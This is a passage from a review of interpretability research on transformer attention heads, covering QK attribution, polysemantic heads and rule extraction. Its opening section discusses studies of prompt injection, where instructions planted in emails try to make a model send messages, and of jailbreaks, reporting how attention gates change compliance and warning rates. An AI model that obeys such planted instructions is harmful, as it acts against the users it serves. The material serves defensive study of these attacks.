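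Only the attention scores changed, so the improvement must have come through them. This shows that attention can control whether an attack works, but not that attacks normally work because of the distraction effect. A model can't follow an instruction that its attention heads can't access, so blocking that access would help regardless of what had drawn attention to the instruction.

Less attention to the planted text also does not reliably mean more safety. Most gates shifted attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted it towards it. Shilov and colleagues tested the two groups of gates separately on emails with planted instructions to send a message. They recorded how often GPT-OSS-20B sent the message and how often it warned about the instruction.

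| Gates in use | Followed the instruction | Warned about it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those shifting attention away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those shifting attention towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

Each group of gates reduced the already low rate at which the model followed the instruction, although one increased attention to the untrusted text and the other decreased it. The gates that increased attention also made warnings far more common. Some heads may therefore carry information from the planted text that helps the model identify it as suspicious.

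Cruder interventions have been less successful. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and found that broad attention statistics did not explain compliance. Adjusting the attention scores of important heads had weak and inconsistent effects, but removing those heads' outputs reduced compliance. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, a study of automatic graders, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) found that a protective instruction that received more attention did not necessarily protect better.

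Another way to look for the cause is to edit the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) averages the states from runs where a model resisted an attack and uses this average to edit the state in runs where it complied. At the most influential layer, this had a much larger effect than inserting states from harmless prompts or random noise of the same size. The state at that token therefore helps determine whether the model complies. But that state combines information from many heads and feed-forward layers, so the result can't show why any of those heads attended to the planted text.

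Role confusion may explain why planted text draws attention away from the user's request. If a head's queries match a feature meaning "this is the user's request", planted text with that feature would get a high score. Shilov and colleagues found a connection between roles and attention in GPT-OSS-20B. Their gates changed attention, which lowered the Userness of planted instructions and helped the probes recognise tool outputs, so attention can also affect the apparent role. Testing whether role confusion draws attention would require breaking down a head's score for the planted text into features, which none of these studies does. Attention Tracker works without this breakdown because it measures only how much attention remains on the request.

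## A repeated name and a multiple-choice answer: tracing a score to pairs of features

QK attribution breaks an attention score into a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out how the model repeats a name and picks an answer to a multiple-choice question. They could change where certain heads attended and what the model answered by editing the features the method identified. The method accounts for the score at each position, but researchers still have to work out by hand how the positions compete for attention.

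### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

QK attribution fills a gap in a method that Anthropic had published four months earlier. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs, which show which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Individual neurons in the feed-forward layers often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so the team replaced these layers with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time.

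Even with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features for an 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. The substitute's activations and output then match the original model's exactly, but only on that prompt.

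The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. An edge from feature s to a later feature t has the strength

edge = zₛ · w

where zₛ is the activation of s, and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t. If the activation is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the edge adds 2 to the input of t. All the edges leading into a feature add up to its total input. About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning the weakest parts typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent.

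Edges can add up like this only if doubling a feature also doubles its effect, which isn't generally true when attention can change. A feature at the current position is part of the query. If it becomes stronger, the scores change, softmax redistributes the weight over all the earlier positions, and the contributions of many other features change. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by recording the attention weights on the prompt and treating them as constants, which is called freezing attention. They do the same with the number that each normalisation step divides by. The graph then shows what moved between positions, but not why the heads attended where they did.

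In one example, Haiku completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" by adding "DAG" after an opening N. The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", while "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that "National" acts mainly by changing the attention weights, which the graph leaves out.

Frozen attention is a more serious problem when the choice of position is what needs explaining. In one prompt, the first sentence mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and the second breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku completes it with "Sally". In the attribution graph, edges run directly from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". The graph shows that the model repeated "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. An induction head would attend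 there because the preceding token was "Aunt". Older methods could show this in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backwards. They found many prompts on which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless".

### Multiplying out a score

Kamath and colleagues train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. At the query position, this lets them write the stream as

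x = Σₘ zₘ fₘ + b + e

where fₘ is the direction of feature m, zₘ is its activation, b is a fixed bias that the SAE always adds, and e is the error, the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reproduce. At the key position,

y = Σₙ z′ₙ fₙ + b + e′

Let S(u, v) be the score that a head would compute if the stream were u at the query position and v at the key position:

S(u, v) = (W_Q u) · (W_K v) / √d

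W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and d is the number of entries in a query. S is bilinear, meaning that doubling either u or v doubles the score, and the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. We can therefore multiply out S(x, y) like a pair of brackets:

S(x, y) = Σₘ Σₙ zₘ z′ₙ S(fₘ, fₙ) + Σₘ zₘ S(fₘ, b) + Σₙ z′ₙ S(b, fₙ) + S(b, b) + terms with e or e′

The terms add up to the real score. If the model normalises the residual stream before computing queries and keys, the feature directions must first go through a linear version of that step. Rotary position encoding complicates the formula further because it makes the query and key matrices depend on position, so part of the score comes from positions rather than from the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues say the method can be extended to such models.

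The table shows how this might look for one head at the second "Aunt" in the prompt, with "Sally" as the key. The numbers are invented, and each side has far fewer features than it would in a real model.

| Query side | Key: name of an aunt or uncle | Key: first name | Key: bias | Key: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Bias | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Error | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

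The 3.0 in the first cell could be the product of activations of 2 and 3 and a match of 0.5 between the two directions. All twelve numbers add up to a score of 6.0. The column for "name of an aunt or uncle" adds up to 3.4, so removing that feature from the key would lower the score to 2.6.

The key-side bias column adds 1.0 to the score but does not affect the attention weight. The bias is the same at every position, so it adds the same amount to every score (leaving aside normalisation and position encoding), and softmax cancels it. But the query-side bias can matter a great deal. Here it contributes 1.2 when paired with "first name", so the head favours names even when no query feature raises their score.

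How well two feature directions match depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can study it without running any prompts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply each feature's direction by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. The results show how a feature at one position would affect where that position attends and how much later positions attend to it. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, features took part in attention most strongly in the middle layers. Liu and Deng also point out that a feature can direct attention without corresponding to any recognisable word, so a label based on words could fail to describe what it does.

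### From a head's score to the model's output

Many heads attend strongly to something that has no bearing on the answer. To find the ones that matter, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which divide each edge of an attribution graph among the heads that carried it. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

loadingₕ = zₛ · zₜ · (fₜ · OₕVₕ fₛ) · attention weightₕ

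OₕVₕ is the head's OV circuit, and the part in brackets measures how strongly the circuit converts the source feature into the target feature. If two heads convert it equally strongly but have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the first has a loading eight times as large. A head with a weight of 0.9 has a loading of nearly zero if the information it copies is unrelated to the target feature.

The calculation would be impractical on the earlier graphs, where an edge could connect features many layers apart. Suppose a model has 30 heads per layer, and information can either pass through one of them or bypass them all. Over ten layers, this gives 31¹⁰ possible routes, or about 800 trillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid these long routes by placing SAE features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Several heads may still contribute to the same edge, but no edge can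 pass through one head after another.

They also tried two other ways of cutting the routes, one using SAEs trained on the output of attention layers and the other using multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues had used to record where information came from and where it went. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph. But the method they chose has no transcoder to stand in for the feed-forward layers, so influence through those layers is no longer linear, and an edge may describe only how the model behaves very close to the prompt in question.

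### "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Mary Sue"

A small set of heads carried "Sally" from its first mention to the second "Aunt". QK attribution showed that their scores depended on matches with features for names in general and with features for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits. They left the OV circuits unchanged, so any head that still attended to "Sally" could have copied the name as before. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The features must therefore have affected the output through attention.

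Repeating one name shouldn't require so many heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, one in a later layer starts attending to it and compensates. When they froze the attention of all the heads they were not editing, they needed to edit fewer than half as many to get the same effect. Switching off a single head can therefore make it look less important than it is.

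The model can attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" only if an earlier head has recorded at "Sally" that it follows "Aunt". A common subset of heads carried nearly all the strong edges between the first "Aunt" and "Sally", and most of these edges turned an "Aunt" feature into a feature for "the last token was Aunt". The scores came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" matching features for a title before a name, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". Much of the score for attending to the previous token in this prompt therefore came from content, not from position alone.

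Position probably matters too. If a prompt mentioned both "Mr. Smith" and "Aunt Sally", a match between names and titles would not be enough to connect "Sally" with the right title. Kamath and colleagues ignored position in this analysis and left the question for future work.

They then changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt after the second "Mary". Haiku continued with "Sue", and the scores showed two separate matches. "Mary" on the query side matched "token after Mary" on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" on the query side matched the same feature on the key side. Crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little to the score.

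A head could not produce this pattern by comparing only one number per token. Say the two query features add p₁ and p₂ to the query token's number, and the two key features add r₁ and r₂ to the key token's number. If the matches contribute 3 and 2, then p₁r₁ = 3 and p₂r₂ = 2. The crossed pairs contribute p₁r₂ and p₂r₁, whose product is also 3 × 2 = 6, so neither can be zero. The head must therefore compare at least two numbers per token, or in mathematical terms, the table of contributions must have a rank of at least 2. This fits the difficulty Jermyn and colleagues had in reproducing attention patterns with pairs of single numbers. Kamath and colleagues call even the two-match picture a "dramatic oversimplification", since several other pairs also contributed.

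### How the model picks option B

The next prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". The graph with frozen attention traced that answer to "B" features at the letter B, but it again did not show how the model chose that option.

Ameisen and colleagues had already found three features that were active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and their interventions suggested that these features were important. They hypothesized that the letter B is first copied to the position of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is active, and that the query at the end of the prompt then matches that feature and retrieves the letter. But they could not confirm this match from the graph, because it was built with attention frozen.

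QK attribution identified a fairly small group of heads that tend to attend to correct answers regardless of the query, because the "correct answer" features on the key side match the query-side bias. The attention score rose further when the query contained features indicating that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question.

Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, from "1945" up to the start of the next option's content. In two further experiments, they also added these features to option A or option C. They made all these changes on the key side, and the model's answer shifted in a way they took to confirm the mechanism. For this prompt, the heads probably attended to option B because its tokens carried features that mark a correct answer.

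The method only partly explained how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, combined with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Most of what reached them from other tokens was hidden in error terms, which have no label and no inputs to trace. Error terms hid even more when Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

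### Yellow bananas and red bananas

In the last case, Haiku had to say whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", but "No" when the prompt said red instead. Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads compared the two words directly, by attending from the colour to "banana". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the one in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this.

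They call these concordance heads and discordance heads. The table shows how each combination of features affected the scores.

| Feature pair | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Higher | Lower |
| Red and banana | Lower | Higher |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit helps activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". When a discordance head attends to the same word, it helps activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". In both prompts, the heads drew on fairly generic noun features at "banana", along with some banana features, which did not explain why the answers differed. The answer depended on which heads copied the information, so a graph that adds all the heads together would miss the difference.

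Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also reversed the answer.

Kamath and colleagues had to change the concordance heads more strongly to turn "No" into "Yes" than they had to change the discordance heads to turn "Yes" into "No". They suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement and that all must agree for a "Yes", while a single mismatch is enough for a "No". They compare this to a person who rejects 24 × 4 = 1023331 because the number is far too large, without working out the product. This is speculation, since they did not identify what each head checks.

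The same heads also distinguished right sums from wrong ones. Haiku answered "Yes" to 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" when the 5 became a 6. A feature for numbers that are 5 apart was active on the query side, and it raised the concordance heads' score for "5" and lowered it for "6". It had the opposite effects in the discordance heads. There was again no clear sign that the model had calculated the sum before checking it.

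Kamath and colleagues also found evidence that does not depend on SAEs or feature labels. They multiplied each head's query and key matrices together and calculated the eigenvalues of the product. When the eigenvalues are positive, a direction present at both positions tends to raise the score, and when they are negative, it tends to lower it. The eigenvalues were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads.

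These interventions are stronger evidence than an attention plot because the researchers predicted which features to change, and the attention or the output changed accordingly. But each result, including one for a French antonym prompt, comes from a single prompt or a few close variants. The feature labels are also human interpretations, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that such labels are usually much too coarse to describe exactly when a feature is active.

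### The same score, a different weight

QK attribution explains scores before softmax, so it doesn't fully explain the attention weights. In the earlier invented example, "Sally" had a score of 6.0. If one rival token scores 4 and ten others score 0, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.86. If the rival scores 7 instead, the weight drops to 0.27, even though the contributions to the score for "Sally" are identical.

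The competing token will often be an attention sink, so to explain why a head attended to "Sally", we would also have to explain why the sink's score was lower.

We can compare the contributions at two positions directly, and any that are equal cancel out. If the prompt also mentioned a friend called Bob, the "first name" feature might add 1.5 to the score of each name. It would then not explain why the head attended more to "Sally", but the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle would.

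Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, including negative ones, which lower a score. But they have no automatic way to find the negative contributions that matter, so someone has to look for them by hand for each head and each possible key.

A score can also be low because a feature is missing. The heads may have ignored "1776" because something actively lowered its score, or because it lacked the "correct answer" features that "1945" had. An inactive feature contributes nothing, so it does not appear in the list for "1776", and readers have to compare that list with the one for "1945" to notice its absence. Ameisen and colleagues had described a similar problem with attribution graphs, which by default show only active features.

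Researchers can also break down a score without an SAE. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) separate a head's queries and keys into a small number of interpretable components. A score is high when a query and a key have matching features in the same component.

### Tools for open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same model. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reported that several teams had reproduced attribution graphs on open models. People had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. But nobody had yet reproduced the extension to attention on an open model. The circuit-tracing software in *Latent Planning Emerges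 with Scale* (2026) still freezes attention. According to the paper, the edges this software calculates are exact but do not include a feature's effect on attention patterns.

An open circuit-tracing tool that includes attention became available on Neuronpedia in April 2026 (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). It uses a method developed by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University and produces graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The tool replaces the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders and its attention layers with Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues designed to separate attention into simpler units (2026, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*).

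Clicking on one of these attention units shows the features that contributed most to its score. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the tool lists pairs of features and "marginal" contributors, which are single features with the contributions of all their pairs added together. In the invented table, the 3.0 for "Aunt" and "name of an aunt or uncle" would be a pairwise contribution, and the column total of 3.4 would be a marginal one.

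Anyone can now enter the "Aunt Sally" prompt and check whether Qwen3-1.7B relies on similar matches. But the lists explain the scores of the replacement units, so supporting a claim about the model's original heads still requires intervening on those heads. Researchers can find suitable heads in another open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with Neuronpedia's *HeadVis*, which lets them search by how strongly heads behave like induction heads or attend to the previous token.

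A graph also describes only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a record of a program running once, because it can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Kamath and colleagues likewise name each head for its role on the prompt they are studying, and generally do not expect that to be its only role. A later study investigated this by following an answer-selection head across many kinds of text.

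## Four attention heads across all kinds of text: why one prompt is not enough

An explanation that fits an attention head on one prompt may fail to predict what the head does on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text. The first head was easy to explain. The second had three unrelated behaviours, the third did something much more general than its name suggests, and the researchers understood only part of what the fourth did.

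They used HeadVis, an Anthropic tool with a public version on Neuronpedia. HeadVis shows the passages where each head attends most strongly and which token attends to which. It can also run QK attribution on any pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues had used this method on single prompts.

### A head that matches rhymes

To find induction heads, Luger and colleagues calculated each head's induction score, its average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed the first occurrence. Induction heads in early layers mostly copied literally. Those in the middle layers often matched more loosely, which the score doesn't measure because it includes only exact repetitions.

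One of these "fuzzy" heads attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so this could not be literal induction. QK attribution showed a match between a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as it does in literal induction, which makes the new line more likely to end after its rhyme too.

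All the fuzziness is therefore in the QK circuit. Other heads of this kind matched words across languages, words with their opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

### A head with three unrelated behaviours

The second head is in an early layer, and previous work found that it helps the model track line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and uses information from character-counting heads in the layer before. On ordinary text, it also connected the pieces of years and long words.

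| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A line break | The previous line break |
| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Long words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

Such a head is polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated behaviours. But token pairs that look different to a person might produce similar queries and keys, in which case the head would have only one behaviour. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours.

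Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a hint, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that determine the attention score. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check whether together they reproduce the original head.

Haiku's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the remaining three digits. When the researchers substituted different years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Attention patterns and QK attributions on individual examples had suggested that the head connects the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. In those examples, the attributions paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three digits.

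Luger and colleagues give no reason for this limit. They had to try the other years to find it, because the query feature in the attribution for 1776 is for "776", and a different feature is active on "987".

### How common polysemantic heads are

*Successor Heads* (2023) had already described a head with two distinct behaviours, promoting the next item in a series (Tuesday after Monday) and helping to complete acronyms.

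A year later, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the ten features most closely associated with each head of GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. They inferred that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different things, though they warn that a small sample of features can make a head look more mixed than it is.

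Larger models may have fewer such heads. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) searched models' weights for 20 relations in four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). Among the heads it could classify, 38 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11 per cent in Llama-3.1 70B had relations from more than one category. These figures are not comparable with the 90 per cent for GPT-2 small, because a head with several behaviours outside the list of 20 would not count.

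A polysemantic head can write a vector in a different direction for each behaviour, so later layers can distinguish the behaviours. A single neuron in a feed-forward layer, however, always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to determine which one is present.

### Answer selection without any questions

Kamath and colleagues had found the third head while studying multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its letter. Luger and colleagues looked at the passages where this head was most active, and none was a multiple-choice question. Such questions are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a whole head is unlikely to be used only for them.

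The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which the researchers say is typical of heads in the middle layers. Principal component analysis didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud.

Attributions were more useful. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the OV circuit always copied whatever the attended token held. The QK circuit matched a key feature that marked some content as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce content of that kind. But the features differed each time. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one general behaviour or many separate ones that follow the same template.

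The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. They found more features that mark relevant content, in contexts well beyond multiple-choice questions. These features are almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so the model can tell them apart, but the key matrix brings them close together, so the head treats them as nearly the same. They found the same pattern on the query side. When they repeated the analysis with a feature for years in the line-width head, all the nearest features were about years.

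Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour, which is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples. They also have no description precise enough for a person or another model to test by going through thousands of passages and noting every case that doesn't fit. "Relevant content" is too loose, since it could describe almost anything a copying head attends to.

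### The city that doesn't belong

The fourth head, also in the middle layers, attends from and to tokens that are mostly places, with some people and teams. At first, the pattern made little sense. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known as a Net. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

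The head seemed to attend more to whatever did not belong. Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in a named country when one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's weights help explain this result. The researchers computed its query for each country and its key for each city in short, separate sentences. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, and compared the directions of the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

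| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country and its cities are somewhat alike. The query and key matrices reverse that similarity, so a country's own cities get lower scores. Softmax gives the weight they lose to the foreign city, even if its own score does not rise. For example, if the four domestic cities each score 3 below the foreign one, the foreign city gets 83 per cent of the weight among these five tokens, compared with 20 per cent when all the scores are equal.

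The researchers call this same-set suppression. It predicts the head's behaviour well in sentences designed to test it, but the evidence from ordinary text was much less clear. Some of the passages where the head was most active had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned only places from one region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues believe they have found only part of what the head does, even with places.

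### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An attention plot shows this weight but not the reason for it. QK attribution showed that the strongest match was between an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambian feature at "a".

The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country in it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The other 51 African countries mostly gave higher weights, with a median of 0.27. This fits same-set suppression, but 0.27 is far below 0.87, so being a country other than Zambia can't be the only thing that mattered about Ivory Coast.

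The Zambian feature had reached "a" through another head. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues searched for heads that attended from "a" to that word and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head responds to. The later head attended to "a" because of the information the earlier head had written there, not because of the word "a" itself.

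### Rules instead of examples

QK attribution explains an attention score on one text, but a rule for new text must also cover features and competing tokens that do not occur in that text. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time, and they point out that this would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between tokens. For example, a head could give one kind of token higher scores than another, so that it attends to the second kind only when the first is absent.

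Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, had tried to extract general rules from the heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each head's output and asked which input features would make a given output feature active. If we leave out biases and errors, the head's contribution to an output feature is

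contribution = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₖ zₖᵢ vₖ

where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i, zₖᵢ is the activation of input feature k at that token, and vₖ is how strongly the OV circuit turns feature k into the output feature. The researchers looked for three types of rule.

A skip-gram rule promotes an output when one thing follows another, with any text in between. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". An absence rule describes an exception, such as the same pattern suppressing "English" when the city is Montreal.

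Absence rules arise from competition for attention. One feature in the first layer was active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends back to "://". The token "twitter" matched "com" better than "://" did, but its value for the output feature was −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". Suppose all activations are 1 and "://" normally gets a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.119, or about 0.095. If "twitter" takes most of that weight and leaves "://" with 0.1, the two together contribute only about 0.006. The drop comes mostly from the weight "://" loses, because the value for "twitter" is only slightly negative.

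Someone who looked only at texts where the feature is active would miss this rule, because they would see web addresses and conclude that the feature responds to all of them.

A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. A head can count using an attention sink. If the sink draws as much attention as ten copies of a word, one copy gets 1/11 of the weight, or 9 per cent, and five copies together get 5/15, or 33 per cent. The output therefore grows with the number of copies. Friedman and colleagues found a few features like this, including one in the first layer that tended to be more active when the word "games" appeared several times.

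### How well the rules worked

The SAE for the input had 24,576 features, so each head had about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features that promoted it most and, for each key feature, the 100 query features that matched it best. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their measured effect on a small set of texts.

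The researchers tested the rules by using them to predict whether a feature would be active on texts they had set aside. Around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and were harder to predict. Absence rules were common in the first layer, where more than a quarter of the features had a possible distractor like "twitter", and even more common in later layers. The researchers also added distractors to the start of texts and found that first-layer features became weaker as they added more copies.

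The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts on which a feature was most active with random texts on which it was inactive. Random texts seldom resemble real matches closely enough to show that a rule is too broad. For example, a rule covering all web addresses would lose few points if "twitter" rarely appeared among the inactive examples.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their rules use one feature at each token, but a score may depend on a balance between several pairs of features. For example, "If" and "then" might match by content but get a lower score when they are far apart. The method also assumes that the features that attract attention are the ones that promote the output, which could be false for a head that attends by position. The input features correspond directly to tokens only in the first layer. In later layers, the rules either refer to features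 that themselves need explaining or leave out the feed-forward layers.

A hundred rules for one feature is also a lot to read. The dictionaries had 2,048 features for each of 144 heads, so at that rate a full description of this small model could run to 29 million rules. That is no easier to take in than the table of token pairs for a one-layer transformer.

### Programs that predict where a head attends

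Shorter descriptions may be possible for many heads. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model the strongest attention weights of a head and had it write a Python program to reproduce them. The program sees only the text and has to predict the whole attention pattern. To score it, the researchers compared the predicted weights Â with the real weights A on new texts:

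overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

The sums run over all pairs of tokens, and an overlap of 1 means a perfect prediction. For each head, the researchers chose the best program from all those they had for the model's heads, which was almost never the one written for that head. The average overlap was 0.69 in GPT-2 small, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in Llama-3B. Without this selection, it would have been about 0.54 in GPT-2 small and 0.35 in TinyLlama.

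Attention sinks make high scores easier to get. If a head always puts 80 per cent of its weight on the first token, a program that puts all the weight there scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67, without predicting where the other 20 per cent goes. That 20 per cent may be the part that depends on the text. Programs that mainly attend to the first token did fit a substantial share of GPT-2's heads.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16 per cent. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent after replacing only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads, so the choice of program for each head matters. In TinyLlama, however, switching off the best-fitting heads did no more harm than replacing them, up to about a quarter of all heads. Hayes and colleagues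 conclude that the first heads they replaced were largely attention sinks that the model could almost do without.

These programs are closer to a testable rule than an attribution is, because they make predictions for any text. The researchers wrote and scored them using TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, though the altered models also performed fairly well on question-answering tests. A program also describes where attention goes but doesn't identify the features that cause it to go there.

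### Reading a feature's role from the weights

A third approach, Liu and Deng's weight-based method from January 2026, uses no example texts. It calculates matches between SAE features and applies softmax to them, as if all the features in the dictionary were competing for attention at once.

They call a feature a query specialist if more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention in at least one head goes to ten key features. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25 per cent of the attention of the ten query features that favour it most. The table shows the average share of features of each kind across all layers.

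| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The method may partly explain the low figures for Llama. Llama's dictionary had 32,768 features, twice as many as Gemma-2-9B's, so each feature competed with more others. In a real prompt, a feature would compete with only a few hundred. A larger dictionary may also split one concept across several features, each with a weaker match.

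Liu and Deng tested the predictions by removing individual features while the models processed text. They compared the effect of each removal with that of removing a feature of similar size that was active at the same token but was neither a specialist nor a hub. Removing a query specialist typically changed the predicted head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison feature, depending on the layer and model. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37, but the absolute effect was small, usually about 0.001 of each later token's attention.

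This makes the method useful for finding features that influence attention. But the weights show only which features would match if both were active, so predicting a head's attention on new text also requires knowing when those features occur together. Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the prompt where it was most active. They also looked only one layer ahead, so they would miss a feature whose main effect comes several layers later.

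### Missing examples and long distances

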